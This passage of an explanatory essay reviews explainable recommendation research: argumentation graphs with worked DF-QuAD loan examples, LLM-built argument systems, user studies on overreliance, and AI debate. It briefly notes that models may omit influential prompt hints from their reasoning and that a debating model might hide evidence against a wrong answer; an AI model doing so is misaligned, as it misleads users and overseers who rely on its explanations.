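Sani and colleagues also checked how often the explanation named the same need and the same item feature as the customer's own review. FIRE's explanations matched the need in 56% of cases for hotels, 57% for films and 50% for restaurants, and the feature in 24%, 50% and 26%. The closest competitor, PRAG, which builds its text from retrieved reviews, scored lower on most of these measures. For restaurants, however, it tied with FIRE on needs and did better on features, with 29%.

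This is an odd test of faithfulness, given that Sani and colleagues start from the observation that reviews aren't the system's reasons. A hotel system could recommend a place because of its location to a guest who later writes about breakfast, and a faithful explanation would then score zero. The 18 participants in the evaluation rated how well the language model did its subtasks, such as extracting needs, rather than whether the explanations helped them.

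The design is still an improvement, because the reasons now come from the model that made the prediction. But FIRE uses SHAP to find them, so they depend on SHAP's baseline. FIRE also selects inputs by the size of their attributions, regardless of sign, so the explanation is faithful only if the language model correctly distinguishes the inputs that counted for the hotel from those that counted against it. And if all the influential inputs concern the customer, the explanation may not mention anything about the hotel.

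### Explanations that feed into the prediction

Wang and colleagues go further and make the explanation one of the inputs. In their system, RecPIE, a language model looks at the places someone has visited and writes one reason why they might like a new place and one why they might not. A second network reads both texts, along with other data about the person and the place, and predicts a rating. Training then rewards the language model according to how accurate the prediction was:

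reward = 1 ÷ (1 + size of the error)

A perfect prediction earns 1, and a prediction that is off by one earns 0.5. The model learns to write reasons that help predict ratings.

RecPIE was trained on 7.5 million Google Maps ratings from around Mountain View, California. On each measure, it did 1.7% to 3.6% better than the best of 21 other systems, and it needed only a quarter of the training data to beat them. This is some evidence against the view that explanations always reduce accuracy, although people still can't interpret the network that processes the explanations.

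Wang and colleagues also recruited 566 people, who imagined having visited ten given places and chose the most informative of five explanations for recommending a new one. Participants chose RecPIE's explanation 61.5% of the time and the runner-up's 16.6%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this measures how plausible the explanations seem, since no participant was judging recommendations based on their own history.

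Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, by deleting places from a person's history. Deleting a place that the explanation mentioned changed the predicted rating 1.71 times as much as deleting one it didn't mention. The ratio was 1.49 for the best of the four other systems tested and 1.04 for PETER. So the explanations tend to name places that matter to the prediction, but Wang and colleagues say nothing in the method guarantees this.

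Unlike a generated review, the text helps produce the rating. But the network also uses the person's history directly, and it may not use the text in the way a reader would understand it. In one example, the network predicts a person's rating of a coffee shop called Red Rock Coffee. The reason in favour is that the person's visits to Alexander's Patisserie suggest they like places with a distinctive atmosphere. The reason against is that the same visits suggest they prefer somewhere more polished. The network gave much more weight to the favourable text and predicted 4.83 stars, and the person gave the shop 5. Someone who saw only the favourable reason would not know that the system had also used the patisserie visits as an argument against going.

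## How can a recommendation be explained by arguments for and against it?

The person choosing a coffee shop in the last example would have learned more from seeing both texts and how the system weighed them. Researchers in *computational argumentation*, a branch of AI, try to produce explanations of this kind. Their systems link arguments on both sides in a graph and calculate a recommendation from the links. The graph also serves as the explanation. A user who disagrees with one of the arguments can object to it and see whether the recommendation changes.

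### Arguments as a graph

An *argumentation framework* is a graph whose nodes are arguments. In P. M. Dung's original 1995 version, the only links are attacks. Anyone judging the arguments should reject those with an accepted attacker, accept those whose attackers are all rejected, and leave the rest undecided.

Systems that explain recommendations usually add *support*, a link from an argument to another that it strengthens, and numbers. Each argument gets a *base score* from 0 to 1, which is how convincing it is by itself. Its *strength*, also from 0 to 1, is how convincing it is after the arguments that attack and support it have had their effect. A framework therefore has four parts:

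framework = (arguments, attacks, supports, base scores)

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a small framework of this kind.

| Argument | Role | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| We should approve this loan | The option | 0.7 |
| She missed two payments, so she may not repay | Attacks the option | 0.8 |
| The credit register lists both missed payments | Supports the attacker | 0.6 |
| Her income covers the instalments | Supports the option | 0.4 |

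Several rules can turn base scores into strengths. A common one is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, whose strength is just their base score, and works towards the option. If an argument has several attackers with strengths v1, v2 and so on, the rule first combines them:

A = 1 − (1 − v1) × (1 − v2) × …

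Two attackers of 0.5 each give 0.75, a single attacker keeps its own strength, and no attackers give 0. The rule combines supporters into S in the same way, then compares the two:

if A is larger: strength = base score − base score × (A − S)

if S is larger: strength = base score + (1 − base score) × (S − A)

If they are equal, the argument keeps its base score. For the loan, this gives

missed payments: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92

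approve: 0.7 − 0.7 × (0.92 − 0.4) = 0.336

If the lender approves only options above 0.5, it refuses. Now the applicant produces a letter in which the bank admits that one of the missed payments was its own mistake. The lender adds the letter as an attack on the second argument, with a strength of 0.8:

missed payments: 0.8 − 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.64

approve: 0.7 − 0.7 × (0.64 − 0.4) = 0.532

The lender now approves the loan. With the original formula, the letter could only have corrected the number of missed payments, but when treated as an argument it could have raised something the form has no box for, such as a hospital stay when the payments were due.

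But somebody has to decide how much weight to give the letter. If its weight had been 0.7 instead of 0.8, the option would have reached only 0.476, and the lender would still have refused.

Somebody also has to choose the rule. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, give the formula for an alternative called *quadratic energy*. It adds up the supporters and subtracts the attackers, then shrinks the difference d to d² ÷ (1 + d²), so small differences count for little. On the original four arguments, before the applicant objects, it gives

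missed payments: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.85

approve: 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.58

So the lender would have approved the loan without the letter. The arguments and their base scores are unchanged. An applicant who sees the graph but not the rule doesn't have a complete explanation of the refusal.

### A film recommender

*Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-developed recommender of this kind. Each argument is a claim that the user likes a certain film, actor, director or genre. The arguments' strengths are ratings from −1 to 1, and the system calculates them with simple averages instead of DF-QuAD.

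In their example, a user has rated *My Fair Lady* 1, *The Birds* 0.4 and *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* −0.8. The system has to predict how much she will like *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, which stars Audrey Hepburn and counts as both drama and romance. It first estimates what she thinks of each feature by averaging her ratings of the films that have it. All three films count as dramas, only the first has Hepburn, and only the last is a romance:

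Audrey Hepburn = 1

drama = (1 + 0.4 − 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.2

romance = −0.8

Next it averages the features of each type. The only actor gets 1, and the genres get (0.2 − 0.8) ÷ 2 = −0.3. Finally it weights the types by how much they matter to this user, here 0.5 for actors and 0.8 for genres:

prediction = (0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × −0.3) ÷ (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.2

This corresponds to three stars out of five. Hepburn and drama have positive ratings, so they are arguments for the film, while romance is an argument against it. When the user hasn't rated any film with a certain feature, the system uses the ratings of similar users instead.

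The system can present its reasons as a table, a short text or a conversation over several turns. The text would tell this user that she should like the film for its actors, since she liked *My Fair Lady* and so seems to like Audrey Hepburn. That is true, but it leaves out romance, which counted heavily against the film. In all three formats, the explanation of a positive recommendation mentions only supporters and the explanation of a negative one mentions only attackers, even though the system weighs both.

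The user gets a set of replies, each of which changes something in the graph. Rago and colleagues specify only the direction of each change, so the new values in this table are invented.

| The user's reply | What changes | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| I dislike Audrey Hepburn | Her rating falls from 1 to −0.5 | −0.38 |
| I don't care about the actors | The weight of actors falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | −0.16 |
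| But I dislike *My Fair Lady* | Its rating falls from 1 to −0.5, which lowers Hepburn to −0.5 and drama to −0.3 | −0.53 |

The user could have got rid of *Breakfast at Tiffany's* by giving it a bad rating, but a reply about the reason also changes the predictions for other films. Suppose Hepburn appears in an unrated drama with one other actor, whose rating is 0 because the system knows nothing about them. The drama's predicted rating was (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 1.3 = 0.32 before the reply about Hepburn, and is (0.5 × −0.25 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 1.3 = 0.03 afterwards. *My Fair Lady* keeps its 1 because the system never overrides a rating the user has given.

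Rago and colleagues prove that when a user says she dislikes a feature that had been supporting a film, the prediction for every unrated film with that feature always goes down. They conclude that the system is scrutable and that its predictions will match a user's taste better the more she interacts with it. The first conclusion seems right, but the second doesn't follow from the proof. Someone who was bored by one Hepburn film might click "I dislike this actor" because it is the closest reply available, and then miss several films she would have loved. Rago and colleagues left a test with users for later because it would have needed a much larger study.

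### Accuracy and the user study

The argument-based recommender was about as accurate as standard ones. A prediction counted as correct if it was within one star of the user's real rating. By that measure, the recommender got 86% right on ratings from Netflix, and 84% and 77% on two sets from the film site MovieLens. The best standard method got 88%, 87% and 82%. On the second MovieLens set, the argument-based recommender was the least accurate of the seven systems tested, but only by two points.

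These tests used the same weights for every user, with genre counting for far more than actors or directors, so the system didn't adapt to what each person cares about. *When factorization meets argumentation* (Zhong and Negre, 2024) describes a later system that learns each user's weights from past ratings and adjusts them to the situation, such as whether the person is watching with children. It was more accurate than Rago and colleagues' system and competitive with methods that can't produce explanations.

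For the user study, Rago and colleagues recruited 75 people online and showed each 70 films to rate. The system then presented three films it predicted they would like and three it predicted they would dislike. Only the 51 people who disagreed with one of these predictions got an explanation. Most of the others had rated too few films or agreed with every prediction.

Before and after the first explanation, participants chose which of nine descriptions fit how the system worked, such as that it picks the most popular films. Significantly more chose the correct one afterwards, whichever format they had seen. But when asked whether they felt they understood the system, they gave about the same answers as before. The diet app's empty explanations had the opposite effect, since they made people feel that they understood without improving their understanding.

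The test wasn't very demanding, though. The correct description was that the system uses ratings to infer which features the user likes, and the text explanation almost states this.

Trust in the system also rose, but it is harder to say whether that is good, because everyone in this group had just seen the system make what they considered a mistake. The study also had no group that received an empty explanation, so the increase may have come from getting any explanation at all. A follow-up, *Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues, 2021), found that users generally preferred more information, but their tastes varied.

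### Arguments written by a language model

Film ratings come as numbers and a database lists the actors, but for most questions somebody has to think of the arguments and judge how good they are. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to do both. One of its examples is the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough. The argument in favour is that milk is a traditional remedy, and the argument against is that no scientific studies have confirmed that it works.

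The language model first writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. In a longer version, it also writes an argument for and against each of these, which makes seven nodes including the claim. The model then reads each argument separately and scores how convincing it is. Finally, an ordinary program, not the language model, applies DF-QuAD and labels the claim true if the claim's strength is above 0.5.

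The claim itself also needs a base score. It can start at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments decide, or the model can supply its own confidence in the claim. This choice turned out to matter a lot. Freedman and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 500 medical claims adapted from exam questions:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ask the model whether the claim is true | 85% |
| Let it reason step by step first | 85% |
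| Ask only for its confidence in the claim | 82% |
| Start from its confidence, add one argument on each side | 83% |
| Start from 0.5, add one argument on each side | 74% |

Results varied with smaller models and other claims, but starting from the model's confidence usually worked better. Freedman and colleagues conclude that argumentation is about as accurate as step-by-step reasoning and also gives a faithful explanation. This is fair for the version that starts from the model's confidence, but much of that version's accuracy seems to come from the confidence itself, which the graph does not explain. Suppose the model starts a claim at 0.9, then writes an attacker of 0.6 and a supporter of 0.3. The claim ends at 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.63, and the program classifies it as true although the stronger argument was against it. If a user asked why, the answer would have to be that the model was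 confident to begin with.

### What an objection can change

A user who disagrees with an argument can lower its score or add a counterargument. In one example, the system wrongly labeled a claim false because an argument against it had a score of 0.9. That argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 changed the verdict to true.

Users can also object to a chatbot's answer, but they can't predict how it will respond. By contrast, Freedman and colleagues prove that in DF-QuAD, adding or strengthening an argument for a claim never makes the claim weaker, and adding or strengthening an argument against it never makes it stronger. An argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers counts as an argument for the claim.

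The guarantee covers only the direction of any change, so an objection may have no effect. If an option has two attackers of strength 1, an objection that lowers one of them to 0.5 doesn't change the option's strength, because the combined attack is still 1. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee.

Yin and colleagues calculate how large a change would have to be. Their links also have weights, which for a film might reflect how much the viewer cares about acting or writing. Their program takes a desired strength, calculates how sensitive the result is to each weight, and adjusts the weights step by step until the result reaches that strength. They have tested it only on artificial graphs. It could help a viewer who thinks a film deserved a better rating find out which of her settings is wrong. It would help a loan applicant less, because applicants don't decide how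 much missed payments count. None of these guarantees means that a user's objection is right, and users can change a correct answer to a wrong one in the same way.

### One graph for many patients

In Freedman and colleagues' method, the model writes new arguments for every claim, so correcting an argument helps only with that claim. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) instead have the model write general arguments in advance and reuse them. They tested their system, ArgEval, on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

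A language model first reads four clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments. For each treatment, it writes arguments for and against, scores them, and sets a condition for which patients each one applies to. The model then only has to extract the relevant facts from each patient's case description, such as age and tumour location. A program removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet, and DF-QuAD uses the rest to calculate how strongly to recommend each treatment. If a doctor corrects an argument's score, the correction applies to every later patient who meets the same condition.

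The test used 360 invented patients, one for each combination of four ages, five levels of general fitness, three tumour locations, three results of a genetic test and two sexes. Rules drawn up with a cancer specialist labelled each of nine treatments as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient. The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the labels. The two language models matched 87.8% and 86.3% when Dejl and colleagues gave them the guidelines and asked them directly, so argumentation doesn't have to reduce accuracy. ArgEval was also cheaper, because most of its work happens only once.

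However, the worst of the 16 versions that Dejl and colleagues tried matched only 44.3%. The versions differed in the model, the depth of the graph, whether the model scored the treatment itself, and whether the model followed a template of questions that a doctor might ask. Only two of them did better than asking the same model directly. The settings that produced the best result with one model gave 70.1% with the other. Someone setting up such a system for a new disease would need labelled cases to find out whether their version worked well.

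The scoring was also lenient. A score between 0.5 and 1 matched "recommended", one between 0.25 and 0.75 matched "maybe", and one between 0 and 0.5 matched "not recommended", so an inconclusive score near 0.5 matched at least two of the three labels. Dejl and colleagues chose these overlapping ranges to allow for uncertainty in medicine, and they report separately how well each version ranked the treatments. The best version also ranked them well.

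To test corrections, Dejl and colleagues took a version that matched 80.1% of the labels and looked at one patient, for whom it had ranked surgery and a high dose of radiation above a more suitable drug. The arguments against the radiation included the valid point that older patients usually do better on a lower dose, but the arguments in favour outweighed them, so the researchers adjusted the scores slightly. The graph already contained the right objection to surgery, but the model had not applied it to tumours in the thalamus, deep in the brain, so they clarified the description of the facts to extract. These two corrections raised the match with the labels to 87.8% across all 360 patients, slightly above what the same model achieved when asked directly.

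This is an impressive gain from correcting one case, and it would be hard to get by arguing with a chatbot. But a third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, so a single correction affected a larger share of patients than it would in a real clinic. The people making the corrections had built the system and knew the right answers. A busy doctor might correct the wrong argument, and that mistake would affect later patients too.

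### Is it faithful by construction?

Dejl and colleagues call explanations of this kind "faithful by construction". This is true of the last step, because the program calculates the recommendation only from the arguments and scores in the graph, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Step-by-step reasoning in a language model has no such guarantee.

But the graph doesn't show where the arguments and scores came from. If the prompt contains a hint that a Stanford professor thinks the claim is false, the model could write a better argument against the claim, or score that argument 0.9 instead of 0.6. The graph would then show a strong argument against the claim but leave out the hint. None of these studies tested this, but models often leave hints out of their reasoning, so there is no reason to expect them to include hints in a graph.

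The film recommender has an advantage over a language model because its numbers come from users' ratings and from averages that anyone can check. A user can follow the explanation from *Breakfast at Tiffany's* back to her own opinion of *My Fair Lady*. With a language model, she can follow the explanation only as far as a score of 0.8, produced by a network whose workings she can't read.

How much it matters why the model wrote an argument depends on what the user wants to do. A doctor deciding on a treatment can compare the argument about older patients with the guidelines, and if the guidelines support it, the model's reason for writing it makes little difference. Someone investigating whether a lender's system is biased does need to know the reason. The system could give the same argument a score of 0.8 for one group of applicants and 0.6 for another, and each graph would look reasonable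 on its own.

### Can people follow the arguments?

The graph is useful only if people evaluate it roughly as the program does. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, tested this with 61 students and a story about buried treasure. Greg says that Hans can't be trusted, Hans says that Irina can't be trusted, and each of them names a place to dig. A careful reader should believe Greg, so disbelieve Hans, and so believe Irina. The students got the arguments as text and a graph of the attacks, and marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided.

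Students judged the arguments in 12 graphs of three to eight arguments each, though each student saw only half of the graphs. Their judgments of an argument fitted their judgments of its attackers in 86.7% of cases. The best formal rules predicted about 75% of their answers. This is well above chance, but many students seem to have ticked "undecided" whenever there was any doubt, which gives the same answer as one of those rules for 48 of the 60 arguments. The students had also discussed each graph in small groups before giving their final answers, which someone reading a refusal letter usually can't do.

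The treasure story kept the students' own knowledge from affecting their answers, but Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, used a real topic and let participants judge how the statements were related. They showed 69 people online one or both of two dialogues about flu vaccines. In one, a speaker claims that hospital staff don't need the vaccine because the virus is only airborne and a mask is enough, and the other speaker replies that it also spreads by touch. At each step, participants said how far they agreed with each statement and whether it was a reason for or against the earlier ones.

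Participants often linked the statements in ways Polberg and Hunter hadn't intended, and sometimes saw a connection without being able to say what it was. They drew on other knowledge, sometimes without mentioning it. Correct new information didn't always change their minds. Polberg and Hunter describe the study as exploratory, but it suggests a problem for any system that sets the links itself. If an applicant doesn't see why an entry in the credit register makes it more likely that she won't repay, the calculation will seem wrong to her even if every step is correct.

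### Argument maps compared with text

Neither study compared a graph with an ordinary written explanation, but *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did, with 204 people. Its system presents the reasons for an answer as an *argument map*, with premises leading to intermediate conclusions and then to the answer. Colours distinguish supports from objections, each box contains only a few words, and users can open or close branches. The map has no scores and doesn't calculate anything. A language model wrote each map for an answer the researchers had fixed beforehand, so the maps don't show how a system reached its answer, and the experiment tests only whether people can use them.

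About half of the participants solved verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. The others solved visual puzzles, in which they had to find the picture that completed a pattern. Within each half, some saw maps and some saw the same reasons as text with headings and bullet points. Everyone answered 15 questions, first alone and then again after seeing the reasons. For five of the questions, the reasons led to a wrong answer.

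| Map compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong answer | 14 points less often | No significant difference |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | 13 points more often | 23 points less often |
| Rejected a correct answer | No significant difference | 19 points more often |
| Satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |

On verbal puzzles, maps reduced overreliance, but only on the hard questions, where people followed wrong answers 20 percentage points less often. The benefit also seemed concentrated among people who say they enjoy thinking hard. On visual puzzles, maps made people worse at both easy and hard questions. People rejected more correct answers, and when they rejected a wrong one, they were less likely to find the right one. They did not follow wrong answers significantly more often.

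Wang and colleagues think a map helps when it has the same structure as the problem. The clues about seven objects are statements that depend on each other, and a map shows which depends on which. A visual pattern isn't made of statements, so people had to translate boxes of words back into shapes, and several asked for highlights on the pictures themselves. This explanation fits the results, though the experiment used only one kind of map and two kinds of puzzle.

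People gave higher ratings to the format that helped them less. On verbal puzzles, where maps worked better, people who used them found them harder to use and thought they had learned less. One complained, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." The maps may have helped by making such mistakes visible. On visual puzzles, where maps worked less well, people found them more engaging and helpful and spent less time on each question, 28 seconds compared with 37. Each participant saw only one format, so nobody was choosing between them, but a company that relied on satisfaction scores would have picked the less effective format for both kinds of puzzle.

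Deciding on a loan or a treatment is more like the verbal puzzles, since the reasons are statements that affect each other. Unlike the puzzles, though, such a decision rarely has a single right answer that follows from the clues. Participants also couldn't edit the maps. Wang and colleagues suggest letting them do so, which would make the maps more like the systems of Freedman and Dejl. Neither system has been tested with users yet.

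## Is an explanation better when the user can ask questions back?

If the refused applicant were talking to a loan officer, she could ask why her neighbour got a loan and she didn't, so the officer wouldn't have to guess whom she was comparing herself with.

Some philosophers think explanation is always an exchange of this kind. *A new dialectical theory of explanation* (Walton, 2004) defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding from the person who answers to the person who asks. By this definition, a letter can be true, complete and clearly written and still fail because the applicant doesn't understand it. The lender can't know this unless she replies. In *A dialogue system specification for explanation* (Walton, 2011), the conversation therefore turns into an examination that tests whether the person who asked has understood.

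### The moves of an explanatory dialogue

A person who asks "why?" may want an explanation or an argument. In *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, Bex and Walton (2011) distinguish the two by purpose. An explanation is meant to help someone understand a fact that both sides accept, while an argument is meant to convince someone who doubts a claim. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" knows that the lender refused her and wants an explanation. If she asks "Why would two missed payments mean that I won't repay?", she probably doubts the claim and wants an argument.

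Bex and Walton set different rules for challenges and requests for explanation. Someone whose claim is challenged has to argue for it or withdraw it. Someone asked for an explanation has to give one or admit that they can't, and the person who asked must then say whether they understood. If it isn't clear which kind a question is, the other side should find out before answering.

These rules come from theory. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, instead derived theirs from 398 real dialogues, taken from journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, question sessions on Reddit and court transcripts. The usual order was:

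1. One side opens, typically with a question.
2. The explainer answers, or first asks what the question means.
3. The other person says they understand, asks a follow-up question or disputes the explanation.
4. If they dispute it, the two sides argue about that point and then return to the explanation.
5. The dialogue ends, and a question about a new topic starts another.

In the second step, the lender could ask the applicant whom she is comparing herself with. It could then tell her that someone with her record needs an income of €40,000, though it could hardly tell her what her neighbour earns. In the fourth step, she could reply that one of the missed payments was the bank's mistake.

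Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol with 14 people playing a railway board game on a computer. A program predicted the opponent's next routes, partly from the opponent's eye movements, and a hidden person typed its explanations to the player. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. This isn't surprising, because the hidden person was following the protocol. The experiment didn't test whether players understood more than they would have from a one-way message.

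The protocol also ends with the asker only saying that they understand, without any test of whether they do. Most kinds of recorded dialogue usually ended with an explanation instead of even this confirmation. This may be how people talk, but it's a weak check, since even the diet app's empty explanations left most people feeling that they understood.

### Answers computed from the model

A system also needs a way to find the answers. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022), a language model is used only to translate the user's question into a command, such as "select these patients", "change this value" or "predict". Another program runs the command on the prediction model and puts the result into a sentence.

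In one example, a user asks what the model predicts for patients over 30 and what would happen if their body mass index rose by 10. The program runs the model on those patients, then runs it again with each patient's index raised. The share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The user can then ask how important body mass index is "for these people" without describing the group again, or ask which patients the model tends to get wrong.

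With the loan scorer, the applicant could ask whether €10,000 more income would have been enough. The program would change her income, get a score of 3 and answer yes. She could then ask whether that would still be enough if she had just moved house, and the program would get a score of 2 and answer no. She would learn about an input the letter never mentioned, because she had thought to ask.

The translation can go wrong. The best version translated 63.5% of test questions about credit data exactly right, 66.4% about criminal defendants and 76.8% about diabetes. When questions combined commands in ways it hadn't seen in training, its accuracy was between 24.1% and 51.2%. Newer language models would probably do much better, but any mistranslation gives the user a true answer to a different question. TalkToModel partly guards against this by repeating the conditions in its reply, for example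 "on data with age greater than 30". Answers about which features matter most depend on attribution methods. The program runs several and uses the one with the highest fidelity, but this doesn't remove the problem of choosing a baseline.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel, which lets users ask questions about a model, with a dashboard of charts and menus. Healthcare workers and graduate students in machine learning used each to answer five questions about a model, such as whether glucose counted more than age for a certain patient. Most healthcare workers (82.2%) and students (84.6%) found TalkToModel easier. Fewer students (53.8%) than healthcare workers (73.3%) said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard. The study shows that people liked looking up such facts by asking, but not that they would make better decisions about patients.

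### Arguing until both sides agree

TalkToModel answers questions but can't learn from an objection. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) describes a dialogue in which the machine can. The machine and the person start with separate argument graphs and different positions on the recommendation. They take turns adding an argument that attacks or supports another to a shared graph. The other side adds that argument to its own graph but gives it its own weight. The exchange ends when both sides are for the recommendation, both are against it, or neither has anything to add.

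Their example has no subject matter, but its numbers match the earlier argument graph for the loan, which gave approval a strength of 0.336. Suppose a loan officer wants to approve and knows two things that the system doesn't. A letter blames the bank for one missed payment, and payslips confirm the applicant's income. The system gives the letter a score of 0.6 and the payslips 0.5. If the officer brings up the letter, the DF-QuAD rule gives

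missed payments: 0.8, because the letter and the credit register cancel out

approve: 0.7 − 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.42

and the system still refuses. If the officer brings up the payslips instead, it gives

income covers the instalments: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

approve: 0.7 − 0.7 × (0.92 − 0.7) = 0.546

and the system agrees to approve. The letter is the stronger argument, but it lowers the case against the loan by only 0.12, while the payslips raise the case for it by 0.3. So the strongest argument isn't always the most effective one.

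Rago and colleagues tested this in simulations, with 1,000 randomly generated disagreements for each setting. The simulated person was somewhat biased against new arguments.

| What the machine does | Disagreements resolved | Of these, resolved in the machine's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up to four arguments at once to a person who never replies | 8.6% | 100% |
| Takes turns, offers its strongest argument, gives the person's arguments no weight | 18.8% | 79.3% |
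| The same, but scores the person's arguments at 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| Scores them at 0.5 and offers the argument it expects to have most effect | 48.4% | 41.5% |
| Offers its strongest argument and scores the person's arguments at 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |

Taking turns increased agreement, but letting the machine change its position increased it most. The machine that accepted every claim from the other side reached agreement most often, mostly by conceding. These disagreements had no right answer, so the simulations can't show whether the agreements were good. Both sides were also always truthful, which a lender can't assume of every applicant.

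### A language model that answers freely

The simplest design is to let a language model write free-form answers. It can handle questions that have no matching command, such as what a term means, and nobody has to build an argument graph.

But its answers may not be faithful. If the applicant asks whether a raise would have helped, a model that doesn't run the scorer may answer from general information about lending in its training data. Follow-up questions may not reveal this, because the answers come from the same source. A student might have asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about every step of carrying the one and received sensible answers, even though the model hadn't done the sum that way.

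A designer can combine the approaches by having the language model choose a calculation, run it and describe the result. The numbers then come from the system, though the description may still distort them.

### Do people like it, and do they decide better?

In *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021) asked 170 people to choose from 30 recommended hotels. Everyone could click on "More on why recommended" to see how past guests had rated the hotel's features. Half could also ask what guests had reported about a feature, then narrow the answer to comments on a specific detail.

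People with the extra options rated the explanations higher on a scale of 1 to 5 (4.17 against 3.92). They also rated the system higher for helping them choose (4.11 against 3.91) and for trust (4.05 against 3.86). Ratings of how well they understood why the system recommended a hotel hardly differed (4.08 against 4.02). Nobody stayed at the hotels, so the study can't show whether the choices were better.

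Only 48% of those who had the extra options used any of them. Presentation seemed to matter a lot, since more than half of the people who saw a table asked what guests had reported, but only 3.7% of those who saw text did. Some participants also wanted to ask why the system preferred one hotel to another, much as the applicant wants to know about her neighbour, but the fixed questions didn't allow such comparisons.

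He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) measured people's decisions in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI means "explainable AI"). They had 306 people judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants first decided alone. They then saw advice from a system that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer.

One group got only the advice. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out different values. A third got the same five through a chat with buttons. A fourth had a chat that also discussed the three features its members had said mattered most to them. The fifth could type any question to an agent based on GPT-4, which ran one of the five methods and described the result.

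| Group | Agreed with the advice | Gave up a wrong answer for right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chat with buttons | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chat about the user's own reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language model agent | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All the explanations made people follow the advice more, including when it was wrong. Only the button chat made people significantly better at accepting correct advice. Overreliance was worst with the agent, and people who used it kept their own correct answers significantly less often than those who used the dashboard. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and every group would have done better on average by accepting all the advice.

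He and colleagues say that chat users had slightly better understanding and slightly higher trust than dashboard users, but neither difference was significant. The dashboard and the button chats made the system seem more understandable and predictable than advice alone did. Users of the agent were significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations at identifying which features the system relied on most.

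The proposed cause is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. A smooth conversation may strengthen this illusion because every question gets a fluent answer. In this study, people who felt they understood more, or found the explanations more useful, also tended to over-rely on the system. That fits the theory but doesn't establish it, because He and colleagues didn't measure the illusion directly. Fatigue could also have contributed. The agent's users took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard and 22 for advice alone, and people who have spent an hour on loan applications may just accept what the system says.

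### When the assistant asks the questions

Asking the user what they mean solves the problem of the missing foil, but it may also make the user less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people and everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Each person read three answers from an assistant, two of which broke a requirement the person had been given. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

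For example, a person needed a new lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended an otherwise suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds on average reading the assistant's answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39%. They felt that the assistant understood them better and were more satisfied, but they did not trust it more. People accepted 60% of flawed answers when the mistake was in a part that the questions had been about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere.

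Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers fit people's preferences better. But even the kind of lock someone wanted is no use to them if it arrives a week late. The assistant's questions probably made people think it had considered their needs, including those it hadn't asked about.

### Two models argue before a judge

If a user doesn't know what to ask, a second system could ask instead. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise systems with more knowledge than they have. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. A user alone may never notice when a model defending a wrong answer leaves out the evidence against it, but an opposing model can spot the omission and has an incentive to point it out. The judge then only has to assess the objection, which should be easier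 than finding it.

Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who has to defend one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. This is a harsh comparison, because an ordinary assistant isn't told to defend a wrong answer. But it tests whether asking questions is enough when the adviser is mistaken.

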